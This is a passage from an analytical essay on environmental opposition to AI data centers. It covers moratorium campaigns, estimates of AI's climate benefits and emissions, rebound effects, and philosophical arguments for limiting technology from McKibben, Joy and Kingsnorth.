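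Several of the club's chapters disagree with its national position. In February the Michigan chapter asked for a temporary moratorium until legislators agreed on a statewide plan (Sierra Club, 2026). The chapter around San Jose, California, followed in September, citing wildlife and habitat (*San Jose Considering Wave of AI Data Center Developments*, 2026). In October the Georgia chapter called for a statewide halt, with conditions for lifting it (Sierra Club, 2026). The conditions include an end to secret contracts, clean energy for all the growth in demand, and the repeal of a tax exemption that could cost Georgia $3 billion in the 2027 fiscal year. Any community that accepts a data center would also receive at least $1 million per megawatt, or $500 million for a 500-megawatt project.

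The Georgia list is far more specific than the call for "adequate regulations" in the letters to Congress, and a legislature could check whether a developer had met it. Circumstances may explain the split better than principle does. New Jersey's governor was willing to negotiate over standards with the chapter there, whereas in Georgia 20 data center bills had failed in one year, so the chapter had little to lose by asking for more.

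### The dispute over federal land

The federal government owns more than a quarter of the land in the United States, which gives Congress some of the leverage that the Dutch parliament had in Zeewolde. Federal ownership also drew in conservation groups that had stayed out of the wider argument. In October 2026 the Wilderness Society called for a moratorium on data centers on public land. Dan Hartinger, its senior policy director, said in Heatmap's *Why the Wilderness Society Backs a Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that the society's mission was public lands and it took no part in the broader debate about AI. He worried that the public might never get the land back.

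On November 5 more than 160 groups sent Congress another letter organized by Food & Water Watch. They backed a bill by Representative Rashida Tlaib to bar AI data centers from federal land, and opposed a Senate bill to speed up permits, which its supporters call a long-sought fix for a slow process. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *More than 160 groups urge Congress to keep AI data centers off* (2026), GreenLatinos put the area under consideration at more than 24,000 acres, with hundreds of miles of new gas pipelines. Jim Walsh of Food & Water Watch said the industry was turning to public land to get around local opposition, which would make the shift an unintended result of the campaign's local victories.

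Other groups made narrower requests. Veterans for Public Lands asked the Interior Department to pause data center projects on federal land and the next Congress to advance a moratorium within its first 100 days, according to EconoTimes' *Veterans Group Urges Interior to Pause Data Center Projects on Federal Land* (2026). A week later, 115 conservation groups made their demand, citing unresolved legal, environmental and tribal concerns, according to Common Dreams.

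The dispute also came to involve the finances of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who leads the White House's work on AI. ProPublica found that he had tens of millions of dollars invested in AI companies. Burgum called the disclosures and ethics "clean as a whistle" and said the investments were in software companies that later turned to AI. Olalde (2026) reported in *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* that a dozen Democrats in Congress have since sought limits, a ban or an investigation. Their party's victory in the midterm elections improves their chances, but President Trump could veto any ban.

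### How many projects have opponents stopped?

Most of the large totals in news reports come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Data Center Watch sells detailed reports on opposition to data centers and describes its work as objective and nonpartisan.

Its first total, in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered the period to March 2025. Only $18 billion of that was for "blocked" projects, meaning local authorities had refused a permit or the developer had withdrawn because of local opposition. The other $46 billion was for "delayed" projects, which had fallen behind schedule but whose developers were still seeking approval. Some delays were modest, and a $3 billion project in Powhatan County, Virginia, stayed on the list after county officials approved it.

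A blocked project may come back. The company Tract withdrew a $14 billion proposal in Arizona in May 2024, and three months later announced a similar one nearby, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the second proposal as a separate project, so it still counts the first as blocked. Without the first proposal, the blocked total would be about $4 billion. The researchers warned that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since projects also fail for lack of power or customers.

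The later totals are much larger. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The second-quarter total fell to 45 projects and $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), though those 45 were still more than half of the large projects the researchers began tracking that quarter. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026), then increased only slightly, to 843.

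Counts of outright cancellations are smaller and probably more informative. According to the Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026), the news site Heatmap found that local opposition ended two American projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The climate company Relae counted 16 cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the planned investment halted that quarter at $64 billion.

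Opposition to data centers is clearly growing, but so is construction. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledges the cancellations and moratoria but calls them only part of the story. Teirstein and Yoder's *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* reports that four technology companies alone expected to spend $670 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

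### Backyards, donors and China

Critics often accuse the opponents of nimbyism (from "not in my backyard"), or wanting the benefits of development while making somebody else live beside it. Data Center Watch has called data centers a new "NIMBY flashpoint" and cites a survey in which most Americans supported building them in general but were skeptical of having one in their own community.

Food & Water Watch can reply that a national halt would protect every backyard equally, but many local campaigners don't share that aim. Levin described coalitions in which one person comes because of climate change, another because the building will be ugly, and a third because they hate AI. The charge of NIMBYism doesn't settle whether a given project is harmful, since somebody who will breathe diesel exhaust has a good reason to object. The charge is more awkward for climate groups, because residents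 use the same complaints about views, noise and farmland to block wind and solar farms.

Local opponents may also be giving up a lot of money. In *Manufactured Outrage* (2026), Power the Future, a group that campaigns for the American fossil fuel industry, says that data centers bring Loudoun County, Virginia, $890 million a year in tax revenue and save the average homeowner there $3,000. Loudoun has the world's largest concentration of data centers, so a county with one or two should expect far less, particularly if it offers tax breaks to attract them.

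Power the Future's main charge in *Manufactured Outrage* is that national environmental groups are running a campaign for the Democrats and using local people to front it. It points out that Food & Water Watch received $6.1 million in 2023 from the Columbus Foundation and $2.15 million from the Santa Barbara Foundation. It argues that both sums came through donor-advised funds, accounts that let wealthy people give anonymously. It traces grants from the foundation of Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire, to a fund that later gave the Sierra Club's foundation $100,000. It also quotes a Food & Water Watch organizer who told *Wired* that New York's moratorium bill was "our idea".

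The documents show national coordination and secretive donors, both common across American politics, but not that donors gave this money to fight data centers. The Wyss grant dates from 2019, before the campaign existed. *Manufactured Outrage* calls the Sierra Club the "campaign architect", but the group opposed a moratorium in New Jersey a month after publication. Power the Future also concedes that the residents at town halls are real and that their concerns about water and bills are legitimate.

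Some donors now fund this campaign specifically. The Climate Emergency Fund, known for supporting disruptive protest groups, has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to people organizing around data centers and AI, according to Waging Nonviolence. Some of the groups didn't yet have a name when they got the money. The fund argues that foundations usually arrive after a movement is already popular, when the best chances to change the law have passed. It has received requests from four continents. Its grants make it harder to describe the movement as purely spontaneous, but the opposition was already large before they were made.

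The evidence for Chinese involvement is weaker. Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind a 40,000-acre project in Box Elder County, Utah, accused local opponents of having ties to China-linked funding networks. Fox News reported the accusation but said it had not independently verified it. Fox did show that CodePink, an activist group that has received money from an American businessman living in Shanghai, had circulated a video attacking the project. This does not show that anyone in China paid for the opposition in Box Elder County, where Trump won nearly 80% of the vote. Food & Water Watch called such claims laughable and said that people with rising electricity bills did not need a foreign power to explain them.

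Food & Water Watch previously campaigned for a national ban on fracking, the extraction of gas by breaking up rock with high-pressure water. Brady (2025) notes that the effort failed and that gas drilling is booming. When New York banned fracking in 2014, Alex Beauchamp, one of the group's regional directors, assumed that other states would follow, but only five states have a ban today. Beauchamp told Teirstein and Yoder that many Republicans opposed fracking at first, but that the oil industry and its allies gradually made the issue partisan. He thinks the data center campaign is now at about the stage the fracking campaign was at before that shift.

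## AI as a tool against climate change

Groups that want to halt data centers rarely discuss how AI might help the climate. Other environmentalists have worked on that question since before ChatGPT was released. Most of them focus on software other than chatbots, such as programs that predict wind or search satellite images, which usually use far less computing power.

### Who makes the hopeful case

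The founding survey is *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019), by David Rolnick, Priya Donti, Lynn Kaack and 19 colleagues. Machine learning is the part of AI in which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules written by people. The survey covers 13 areas, from electricity to finance and education. The researchers marked some uses as high leverage, some as bringing benefits only in the long term, and some as uncertain because they might raise emissions. They did not claim in the survey that AI as a whole would save more carbon than it emits. Several of them founded Climate Change AI, a non-profit that runs workshops and funds research.

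Rolnick has since grown tired of companies that do make that claim. *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), by the energy analyst Ketan Joshi, quotes a social media post on the subject in which Rolnick wrote that the AI that helps the climate is mostly different from the AI that uses a lot of energy, and that "We can have the former without the latter."

WWF's Swedish branch works more closely with business. It wrote its 2025 report, *How AI can Unlock Green Transformation*, with AI Sweden, the country's center for applied AI. Low describes the report as a primer on opportunities in food retail and beyond, aimed at making AI "net-positive". Food retail matters to conservationists because farming takes up so much land and people throw away so much of what it produces. One existing product, from the company Winnow, uses cameras to identify what restaurant kitchens throw away. The World Resources Institute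 also works with technology companies, and it runs a service that tracks forest loss by satellite.

Friends of the Earth in England, Wales and Northern Ireland is more guarded. Its 2025 report with We Are Open, *Harnessing AI for Environmental Justice*, gives campaigners seven principles for using AI. Campaigners are supposed to consider the whole life of the hardware and software, from mining to disposal, and whether their use of AI might worsen inequality. The American branch of Friends of the Earth helped commission Joshi's attack on the industry's climate claims. One of Low's interviewees doubted the whole search for AI solutions, arguing that much of what climate action needs is social and organizational.

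Ecomodernists are the least worried about AI's electricity use. In *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015), a group of scholars and activists argued that people can best protect nature by farming and living more intensively on less land, with plenty of clean energy. On that view, AI can use a lot of electricity as long as the electricity is clean, and demand from rich customers who want power day and night might finally get new nuclear reactors built. There is some evidence for this. According to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), data center companies' agreements to buy power from small modular reactors grew from about 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts a year later. But the agency expects the first of those reactors around 2030, and in the meantime developers are installing gas turbines.

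### Forecasting and balancing a power grid

A grid operator has to match supply and demand every second. The day before, its staff forecast how much power people will use and how much wind and solar farms will produce. Because the forecasts may be wrong, they also keep some gas or coal plants running below full output, ready to cover a shortfall. An AI model trained on years of weather and power data can reduce forecast errors, so the operator can hold fewer plants in reserve and waste less wind and solar power. Other programs shift demand, for instance by charging electric cars when the wind is blowing. These tools cut emissions only if power plants burn less fuel as a result, which requires operators to trust the forecasts enough to act on them.

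Weather forecasts are improving. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learning model every day beside its physics-based one. The center reported gains of up to 20% on many measures of accuracy, using roughly a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The model was trained on decades of weather records and can only forecast weather.

On the demand side, the company Emerald AI ran a trial in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2025. Its scheduling software, which is also specialized, slowed computing jobs that could wait, cutting the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours of peak demand. AI's own electricity use was part of the problem the software addressed. Neither the European center nor Emerald AI measured a change in emissions.

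Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, said in 2019 that its forecasts had made wind power about 20% more valuable. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites this well-known figure as evidence of what AI can do for grids, but it is hard to interpret. The gain was in money, because power that a wind farm promises a day ahead is worth more. DeepMind also compared its results with making no promises at all, which is a weak baseline.

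### Finding new materials

Many low-carbon technologies would benefit from a better material, such as a cheaper battery electrode. There are far more possible crystals than chemists could ever make, and an accurate simulation of one can take hours. A model trained on past simulations can estimate in a fraction of a second whether a crystal would be stable. Researchers use such models to discard most candidates, then accurately simulate the rest and send a few to the laboratory. With this method, DeepMind's GNoME identified more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, over 45 times the number scientists had previously found, according to Stern and colleagues.

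With Microsoft's MatterGen, a user first specifies a property, and the model proposes crystals that should have it. MatterGen is generative, like a chatbot, but it is specialized and produces only crystals. In January 2025 its developers reported that they and their collaborators had made one of the proposed crystals, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. They had asked for a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and measured 169, which is close for a first attempt. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later argued that the compound matched one already in the model's training data, so the experiment may be weaker evidence that MatterGen can discover new materials than it first seemed.

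After making a sample of a material, engineers still have to show that it lasts and that a factory can produce it cheaply, which often takes a decade or more. Even then, the material cuts emissions only when it replaces something dirtier. Any emissions savings from the AI models of 2025 will therefore mostly come after 2035, the year used in the main estimates of AI's climate benefit.

### Detecting methane leaks and deforestation

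Methane, the main component of natural gas, traps about 80 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide over 20 years. It absorbs certain infrared wavelengths, so a large leak appears in some satellite images as a faint plume. A neural network (a type of AI model) trained on images of confirmed plumes can search thousands of images for new ones. An analyst checks the results and alerts the government or company responsible. Someone must then stop the emissions, for example by repairing a valve or relighting a flare.

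The UN Environment Programme uses specialized AI models to detect methane leaks in satellite data and sends alerts about them. In October 2025 it reported that governments and companies had responded to 12% of its alerts, up from 1% a year earlier. Because most alerts still go unanswered, finding more leaks would probably help less than getting operators to fix the ones already found.

Forest alerts work in much the same way, but they detect freshly cleared land instead of plumes. Moffette and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the alerts that the World Resources Institute distributes through its Global Forest Watch website. In central Africa, deforestation became 18% less likely in places where somebody had subscribed to them. They found no clear effect in South America or Asia. The alerts were equally available in all three regions, so the difference presumably lies in who received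 them and what power they had to act.

### Does AI save more than it emits?

Nicholas Stern, the economist who wrote the British government's 2006 review of the costs of climate change, is the most prominent person to have argued that AI can help fight it. He made the argument in a guest post on Google's website (Stern 2024) and then in a 2025 paper, both titled *Green and intelligent*. In the paper, Stern and colleagues estimate that AI could cut yearly emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2035, and that data centers would emit 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. Six of the paper's eight authors work at Systemiq, a consulting firm that holds the underlying data and has not made them public.

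The estimates cover three sectors. In electricity, they assume that AI raises the output of existing wind and solar capacity by up to 20%, which would save 1.8 billion tonnes. In food, AI would help companies design better-tasting substitutes for meat and dairy. The substitutes' market share would be about 8–14% without AI, 18–33% with AI in an ambitious case, and 27–50% in a highly ambitious one. The increase would save between 0.9 and 3 billion tonnes. In road transport, shared cars and cheaper electric cars would save 0.5 to 0.6 billion tonnes.

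More than half of the top estimate depends on people giving up meat and dairy. In the highly ambitious case, substitutes in every category cost no more than the products they replace. Sales of plant-based meat in the United States have been falling for several years, so this is a bold assumption regardless of one's view of AI.

The electricity figure also looks high. Grid operators in most countries discard less than a tenth of their wind and solar power, so better forecasting alone could hardly add 20%. According to *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, a summary from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, the IEA calculated that emissions in 2035 would be 120 million tonnes lower if AI increased the use of renewables by 1%. At that rate, Stern and colleagues would need an increase of about 15% to get their 1.8 billion tonnes. The two estimates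 are therefore fairly close on the emissions avoided by each extra unit of clean power, but differ on how many extra units AI can deliver.

The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that AI could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 in the sectors that use energy, such as industry, transport and buildings. The agency counts only applications that already exist and assumes that companies adopt them everywhere they reasonably can. Examples include a better fuel mix in cement kilns, which can improve energy efficiency by more than 2%, and automatic control of heating and cooling, which can save a building around 10% of its energy. The estimate leaves out scientific breakthroughs and food, so it overlaps very little with Stern's and can't really confirm it.

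The IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" that would ensure the wide adoption this number assumes, and that the total effect could be marginal. In its 2026 update, it reports that energy companies consider their lack of digital skills the biggest obstacle. Newspapers mostly passed over the warning. Axios (2025), in *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"*, led with the agency's reassurance about data centers. Claude Turmes, a former Luxembourg minister, told the Guardian that the 2025 report was a "welcome gift" to the Trump administration and its technology backers, a remark PC Gamer repeated in *Report estimates AI energy demands will quadruple in the next few years*. His complaint that the agency had failed to recommend regulation does not challenge its calculations.

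The table compares the savings with the emissions of all data centers in 2035, in billions of tonnes. For Stern and colleagues, the favorable case pairs their highest saving with their lowest emissions, and the unfavorable case pairs their lowest saving with their highest emissions. For the IEA, the favorable case assumes full adoption and the 350 million tonnes it now expects from data centers. The unfavorable case assumes that a tenth of the savings materialize and uses the 500 million tonnes that IEA analysts, writing in the Italian magazine RiEnergia, gave for rapid AI growth. The tenth is arbitrary because the IEA gives no figure for weak adoption.

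| Estimate | Case | Avoided | Emitted by data centers | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern and colleagues | Favorable | 5.4 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| Stern and colleagues | Unfavorable | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| IEA | Favorable | 1.4 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| IEA | Unfavorable | 0.14 | 0.5 | −0.36 |

Stern's estimate of the net effect on emissions stays positive because even its pessimistic end assumes that the applications succeed. By the IEA's numbers, AI breaks even on emissions if a quarter of the possible savings materialize, or a bit over a third if data centers grow quickly. I find this threshold useful for framing the disagreement, because reaching a quarter is plausible but not guaranteed.

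The comparison overstates AI's emissions in one respect, because data centers also store files and stream films. But it leaves out emissions from chip factories, backup generators and the oil that AI helps companies find. Even with full adoption, the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes of savings would equal about 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035, much less than climate targets require.

### The rebound effect

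Both estimates also leave out most of what people do with the money and time that AI saves them. Suppose a delivery company burns 1,000 liters of diesel a day, and routing software cuts the fuel per parcel by 10%. The same parcels now take 900 liters. Because deliveries cost less, the company lowers its prices and customers order 6% more. It now burns 954 liters, so more than half of the saving is lost. If customers ordered 15% more, it would burn 1,035 liters, more than it did before it bought the software.

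The IEA's example of a rebound effect is self-driving cars. Software may drive each car more efficiently than a person would, but if the cars are cheap and pleasant enough, people will switch to them from buses and trains. Stern and colleagues count shared cars as a saving and do not model this switch. They acknowledge leaving out rebound effects, but suggest that including "positive" ones, such as using spare energy to capture carbon, would make AI's benefit larger. It would, but it would be odd to include those and leave out the ordinary ones.

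AI computing has followed the pattern. The IEA says that the energy needed for an AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If both figures hold for the same year, those data centers used enough electricity in 2025 to do at least 15 times as many of the previous year's tasks. Cheaper computing explains only part of this growth. Companies also began selling services that hardly existed before, such as video generation and long tasks that a model carries out alone, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

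The largest rebound may come through economic growth. The IEA estimates that if AI makes economies more productive, the world could use 1–4% more energy in 2035 than it otherwise would. It most recently estimated that AI could save 13 exajoules, or about 3% of the energy that consumers and businesses use. These percentages have slightly different bases, but they are close enough that growth could cancel the whole saving. The growth could also occur without the saving, because it would come mostly from office work in rich countries, while the saving depends on factories, buildings and vehicles. The extra carbon emissions would depend on how clean the additional energy is. The IEA also expects energy policy and energy technology to affect total demand much more than AI-driven growth will.

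### Joshi's review of the industry's claims

*The AI Climate Hoax* appeared in February 2026, just before an international AI summit in New Delhi. Six organizations commissioned it, including Beyond Fossil Fuels, Stand.earth and the Green Web Foundation. In September and October 2025, Joshi recorded all 154 statements in eight prominent sources that some use of AI reduces emissions, noting the type of AI and the best evidence cited for each.

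Of the 154 claims, 150 concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI, which includes prediction, image recognition and robots. The other four concerned consumer generative AI, general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. All four came from a 2023 Microsoft guide, and one was simply that programmers write code faster with Copilot. Joshi contrasts this with projections from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030. Joshi concludes that companies are using the good reputation of traditional AI to excuse the pollution from generative AI.

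The evidence was often thin. Published academic papers supported 26% of the claims and corporate publications 29%, while 36% had no supporting evidence. Google had repeatedly said that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030, and Joshi traced the figure to a 2021 blog post in which the consulting firm BCG cited its experience with clients. Google also credited its mapping tool for solar panels with helping partners to avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions in 2024. That figure counted the entire saving from the panels, although people would surely have installed many of them without the tool. The IEA took a claim about fuel savings on cruise ships from a website with no named human authors.

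The finding about types of AI is the stronger of the two. Companies had every reason to pick their best examples, and they found almost none involving chatbots. The result depends somewhat on definitions, because Joshi counts narrow generative models, such as one that proposes chemical structures, as traditional AI. But that seems reasonable when the question is what the huge new data centers are for.

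The Green Web Foundation announced in *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* that 74% of the industry's claims were unproven. That figure is Joshi's count of claims that cited no published academic paper, but a company can report a real saving on its website. The claims also didn't all come from the industry. Four of the eight sources were Microsoft's and one was Google's, but two were chapters of the same IEA report and one was the paper by Stern and colleagues. Joshi did not test the modeling behind the large totals, so the review can't support its statement that a net benefit "lacks any credible basis". It also describes Stern's result as a 36% reduction in emissions, whereas Stern and colleagues wrote that AI could close 36% of the gap between current pledges and a more ambitious path in their three sectors.

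Google defended its estimates, Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not respond, according to the Guardian article that e-mc2.gr reposted as *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*. None of them seems to have cited a chatbot that measurably cut emissions.

Such an example may still emerge. General-purpose models have become much better at writing scientific software since Joshi collected the claims, and researchers could use them to build better forecasts or search for materials. That would make the two kinds of AI harder to separate than Rolnick and Joshi suggest. For now, a government could support forest alerts and grid forecasting without approving any particular hyperscale data center.

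### What would settle the question

Companies would first have to publish how much electricity they use for each kind of AI. Joshi found that Google, Microsoft and Meta all blame AI for their rising energy use, but none reports a useful figure for AI's share. Google has estimated how much energy a single text query uses, so it could presumably estimate the total.

The savings are harder to measure because they depend on what would have happened without AI. A property company with 200 similar buildings could install AI controls in 100 chosen at random and compare energy use in both groups over several years. A grid operator could alternate weekly between its old and new forecasts and record how much fuel its power plants burned. The study of forest alerts came fairly close to this kind of controlled comparison by comparing places with and without subscribers.

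Researchers would also have to record both total energy use and energy per parcel or building, or they would miss the rebound. In the delivery example, the company's software supplier could truthfully advertise a 10% saving in all three cases, including the one where the company burned more diesel. Nobody can run an experiment on economic growth, so that part of the answer will have to come from models like the IEA's.

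## The argument that technology should have limits

Clean electricity and honest accounting would answer much of the environmental criticism of AI. Some environmental writers would still object even if every data center ran on surplus solar power, because they think people should not build certain machines.

Environmentalists who argue that technology should have limits took most of their ideas from four twentieth-century writers. Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology, described large states and industries as a "megamachine" whose parts are people. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that the search for the most efficient method spreads through every part of life until nobody is really choosing it. Ivan Illich, a priest turned social critic, thought that a tool helps people up to a certain scale and then starts to harm them, as when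 cars spread a city out so far that people can no longer walk to work. The economist E. F. Schumacher, in *Small Is Beautiful* (1973), wanted tools that ordinary people could afford and understand. An AI model that only a few companies can afford to train does not meet that standard.

### McKibben's case, premise by premise

Bill McKibben's *The End of Nature* (1989) was an early popular book on climate change, but it also had a philosophical argument. Once people had altered the weather, no place on Earth was independent of them, and McKibben thought that nature's meaning lay in its independence. *Enough* (2003) makes a similar argument about human beings. It deals mostly with genetic engineering and only briefly with AI. Margaret Atwood's review in The New York Review of Books sets out most of the steps:

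1. People find meaning in struggling against their own limits. A marathon is worth running because it is hard.
2. Some technologies would remove those limits. A child whose parents had bought genes for talent or cheerfulness could never be sure that an achievement, or even a good mood, was really her own.
3. Few people could stay out of it. Parents would have to keep up with other parents, and each child would soon be as outdated as last year's car. Ronald Bailey's *Enough already*, a hostile review, quotes McKibben calling these "the most anti-choice technologies" ever conceived.
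4. Human beings are already good enough. McKibben accepts vitamins, plastic surgery and screening embryos for inherited disease, but not adding genes to improve a child.
5. Societies can refuse a technology. His examples are the Amish, the samurai who rejected guns, China's abandonment of advanced sea power, and the atomic bomb.

McKibben's examples of refusal are the weakest part of his argument. Japan's rulers could let guns fall out of use because the country was at peace and nearly closed to foreigners, and it rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853. The Amish are protected by a country that refuses very few technologies. A better example came after McKibben wrote in 2003. When a Chinese scientist produced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, other scientists condemned the work and China imprisoned him. But no government thought that forgoing gene-edited babies would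 make it lose a war, whereas American officials regularly say they must stay ahead of China in AI. Atwood agreed with McKibben about what people should do but was "not too sure" they would do it.

*Falter* (2019) connects this argument to climate change. McKibben calls civilization the "human game" and says that players must keep it going and keep it human. Global heating threatens to end the game, while AI and genetic engineering could let it continue with nothing recognizably human in it. John Foster's review of *Falter*, for the British think tank Green House, compares the second threat to letting footballers carry automatic weapons, because the match would still produce a result but would no longer be football.

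Foster finds McKibben's remedies, solar panels and nonviolent protest, "almost comically helpless". He also objects that *Falter* puts too much blame on billionaires who admire the novelist Ayn Rand, and too little on the public's appetite for what they sell. That criticism has grown stronger since 2019, because AI is now so widely used that a campaign for limits has to persuade users as well as owners.

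### McKibben on survival and meaning

McKibben has two objections to advanced AI, and the simpler one is that it might kill everyone. In March 2023 he supported an open letter that asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. His newsletter post *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient--Even Lovely* said that ten percent of the people inventing these systems thought the technology might wipe out humanity. That understates the concern in the survey he seems to have had in mind, in which the median researcher gave a 10% chance that people would lose control of advanced AI and either die out or permanently lose power.

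McKibben has been less consistent about how capable AI is. In early 2026, in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, he called its usefulness "a very open question" and gave space to critics who thought language models were near their limit. That September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in alarm, and a scientist there put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. In *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*, McKibben (2026) took the warnings seriously and urged politicians to take up AI and climate change together. He noted that industry leaders had just voiced support for slowing down, something he had never seen in the long fight over fossil fuels.

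McKibben also objects to AI that works as intended. He told Scientific American, in *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology*, that such AI would still bring "the supplanting of human beings as the measure of meaning". McKibben (2026), in *A human environmentalism*, illustrates this with chatbots that imitate *New Yorker* cartoons, down to the artists' signatures. He grants that the world would get along without the cartoons, but he minds that a machine has taken over something people enjoyed doing. He turns down offers to have AI write his letters for the same reason: "The point is the doing." He also cites a letter from prominent mathematicians, who complained that AI was producing results without the understanding that years of training are supposed to develop.

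The marathon is an awkward example for this argument because people still run marathons more than a century after the invention of the car. Chess players have also kept playing since computers overtook them. The cartoonists' case is harder to answer because they need to be paid, and a hobby is a poor replacement for a profession. McKibben's worry therefore seems better founded for work than for human activity in general. The claim that the doing is the point is also easier to make about drawing a cartoon than about developing a cancer drug.

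### Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, reached some of the same conclusions from inside the computer industry. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building devices from individual atoms and molecules) could make humans an endangered species. His main reason was that the products might copy themselves, which a nuclear bomb cannot do. He also thought small groups could misuse these technologies without rare materials or large factories. Douglas Dixon's *Manifest Technology* reports that Joy wanted public discussion of voluntary relinquishment, in which scientists would give up some lines of research altogether.

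Technology enthusiasts replied within weeks. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called relinquishment unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring people who had already studied the problem. One difficulty is that the same knowledge often has both good and bad uses, as when virus research helps with both vaccines and weapons.

Joy's proposal would be easier to enforce for AI than he expected, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialized chips and a visible supply of power, which inspectors could look for. But a finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, which is close to what he feared.

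### Degrowth and Kingsnorth's Machine

Degrowth writers want rich countries to produce and consume less, in a planned and fair way. Some of them would object to AI even if its carbon footprint were low. No Tech Magazine's *What to limit, and how and why* (2021), drawing on Illich, puts the social harms of technology first. It argues that limits should come from a common will to protect ordinary life from industry, and that experts and ecological indices can't set them.

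Illich called good tools "convivial", meaning that they leave their users more independent and creative. *Artificial Intelligence in a degrowth context* (2024) applies this idea to machine learning. A program for identifying birds that a village could run and alter on an old laptop would probably count as convivial, but a chatbot that people rent from a distant company and cannot inspect probably would not, even if it ran on clean electricity.

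Some ecological economists now treat rapid progress in AI as a fact to plan for. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) describe AI as advancing exponentially and expect profound effects on wellbeing, equality and the environment. The "alignment" in their title is AI safety's term for making AI pursue the aims people intend. The Great Simplification's *A Country of Geniuses* (2026), a podcast episode about energy and the economy, describes AI as the "Superorganism building its own cognitive layer" to join its fossil-fueled muscles, where the superorganism is the world economy. If the whole economy is driving AI, restraining one company will do little, because another will take its place.

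Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer, goes further than any of them. Cleveland Review of Books' *What Moloch Wants* recounts that he once chained himself to a bridge to stop a road from being built, and later lost faith in environmentalism and became an Orthodox Christian. His *Against the Machine* (2025) uses "the Machine" for the alliance of technology, money and state power that has been remaking the world since the Industrial Revolution, and treats AI as its latest stage. The review *‘Against the Machine’ should be discussed everywhere* (2025) quotes his view that the West's upheavals have "historical, technological and ultimately spiritual roots", so replacing the people in charge would not end them.

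Kingsnorth means "spiritual" literally. In 2023 the journalist Ezra Klein reported that many AI developers felt a responsibility to usher a new form of intelligence into the world. McKibben thought they sounded like cultists. Kingsnorth asked who or what they were ushering in, and seriously considered that it might be a malign spirit. Readers who don't share his religion can discount this idea and still accept much of his history, but they won't have his strongest reason for refusing AI completely.

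Kingsnorth mostly advises individuals to decide which technologies they will not use and keep to that decision. Elizabeth Wainwright's *Rerouting to find meaning*, in the environmental magazine *Resurgence*, places him in the tradition of Mumford and the farmer and essayist Wendell Berry, and says he offers no neat answers. *The Cassandra of ‘The Machine’*, in *The New Atlantis*, calls his critique "frustratingly broad" but not necessarily wrong. This breadth is a practical problem because a case against industrial civilization gives legislators no way to distinguish dangerous AI systems from harmless technologies.

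Some opposition to data centers is also religious. Front Porch Republic's *In Defense of Our Country* (2026) urges resistance to AI and the buildings that house it, and treats "the holiness of the world" as the central issue.

A small violent fringe has attacked technologists. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three Americans with bombs between 1978 and 1995, and a Mexican group injured two academics in 2011. Mainstream environmental organizations reject such violence, and McKibben calls for slowing AI by "peaceful means".

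### Two versions of precaution

The precautionary principle offers governments a more usable rule. In its weak form, lack of full proof is no reason to delay protection against a serious threat. The Rio Declaration, adopted by governments at a UN conference in 1992, adds that the protection should be cost-effective. Several environmental treaties are based on the Rio principle, and *A precautionary approach to artificial intelligence*, an opinion article in Gulf Times, recommends it for AI.

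The strong form of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to do something that might be dangerous must first show that it is safe. A meeting of scientists and campaigners at Wingspread, Wisconsin, endorsed this reversal in 1998. The blog post *Taking AI risks seriously*, by iamgrootel, applies it to AI. Critics would only have to show that a catastrophe is plausible, while developers would have to prove that their systems are safe.

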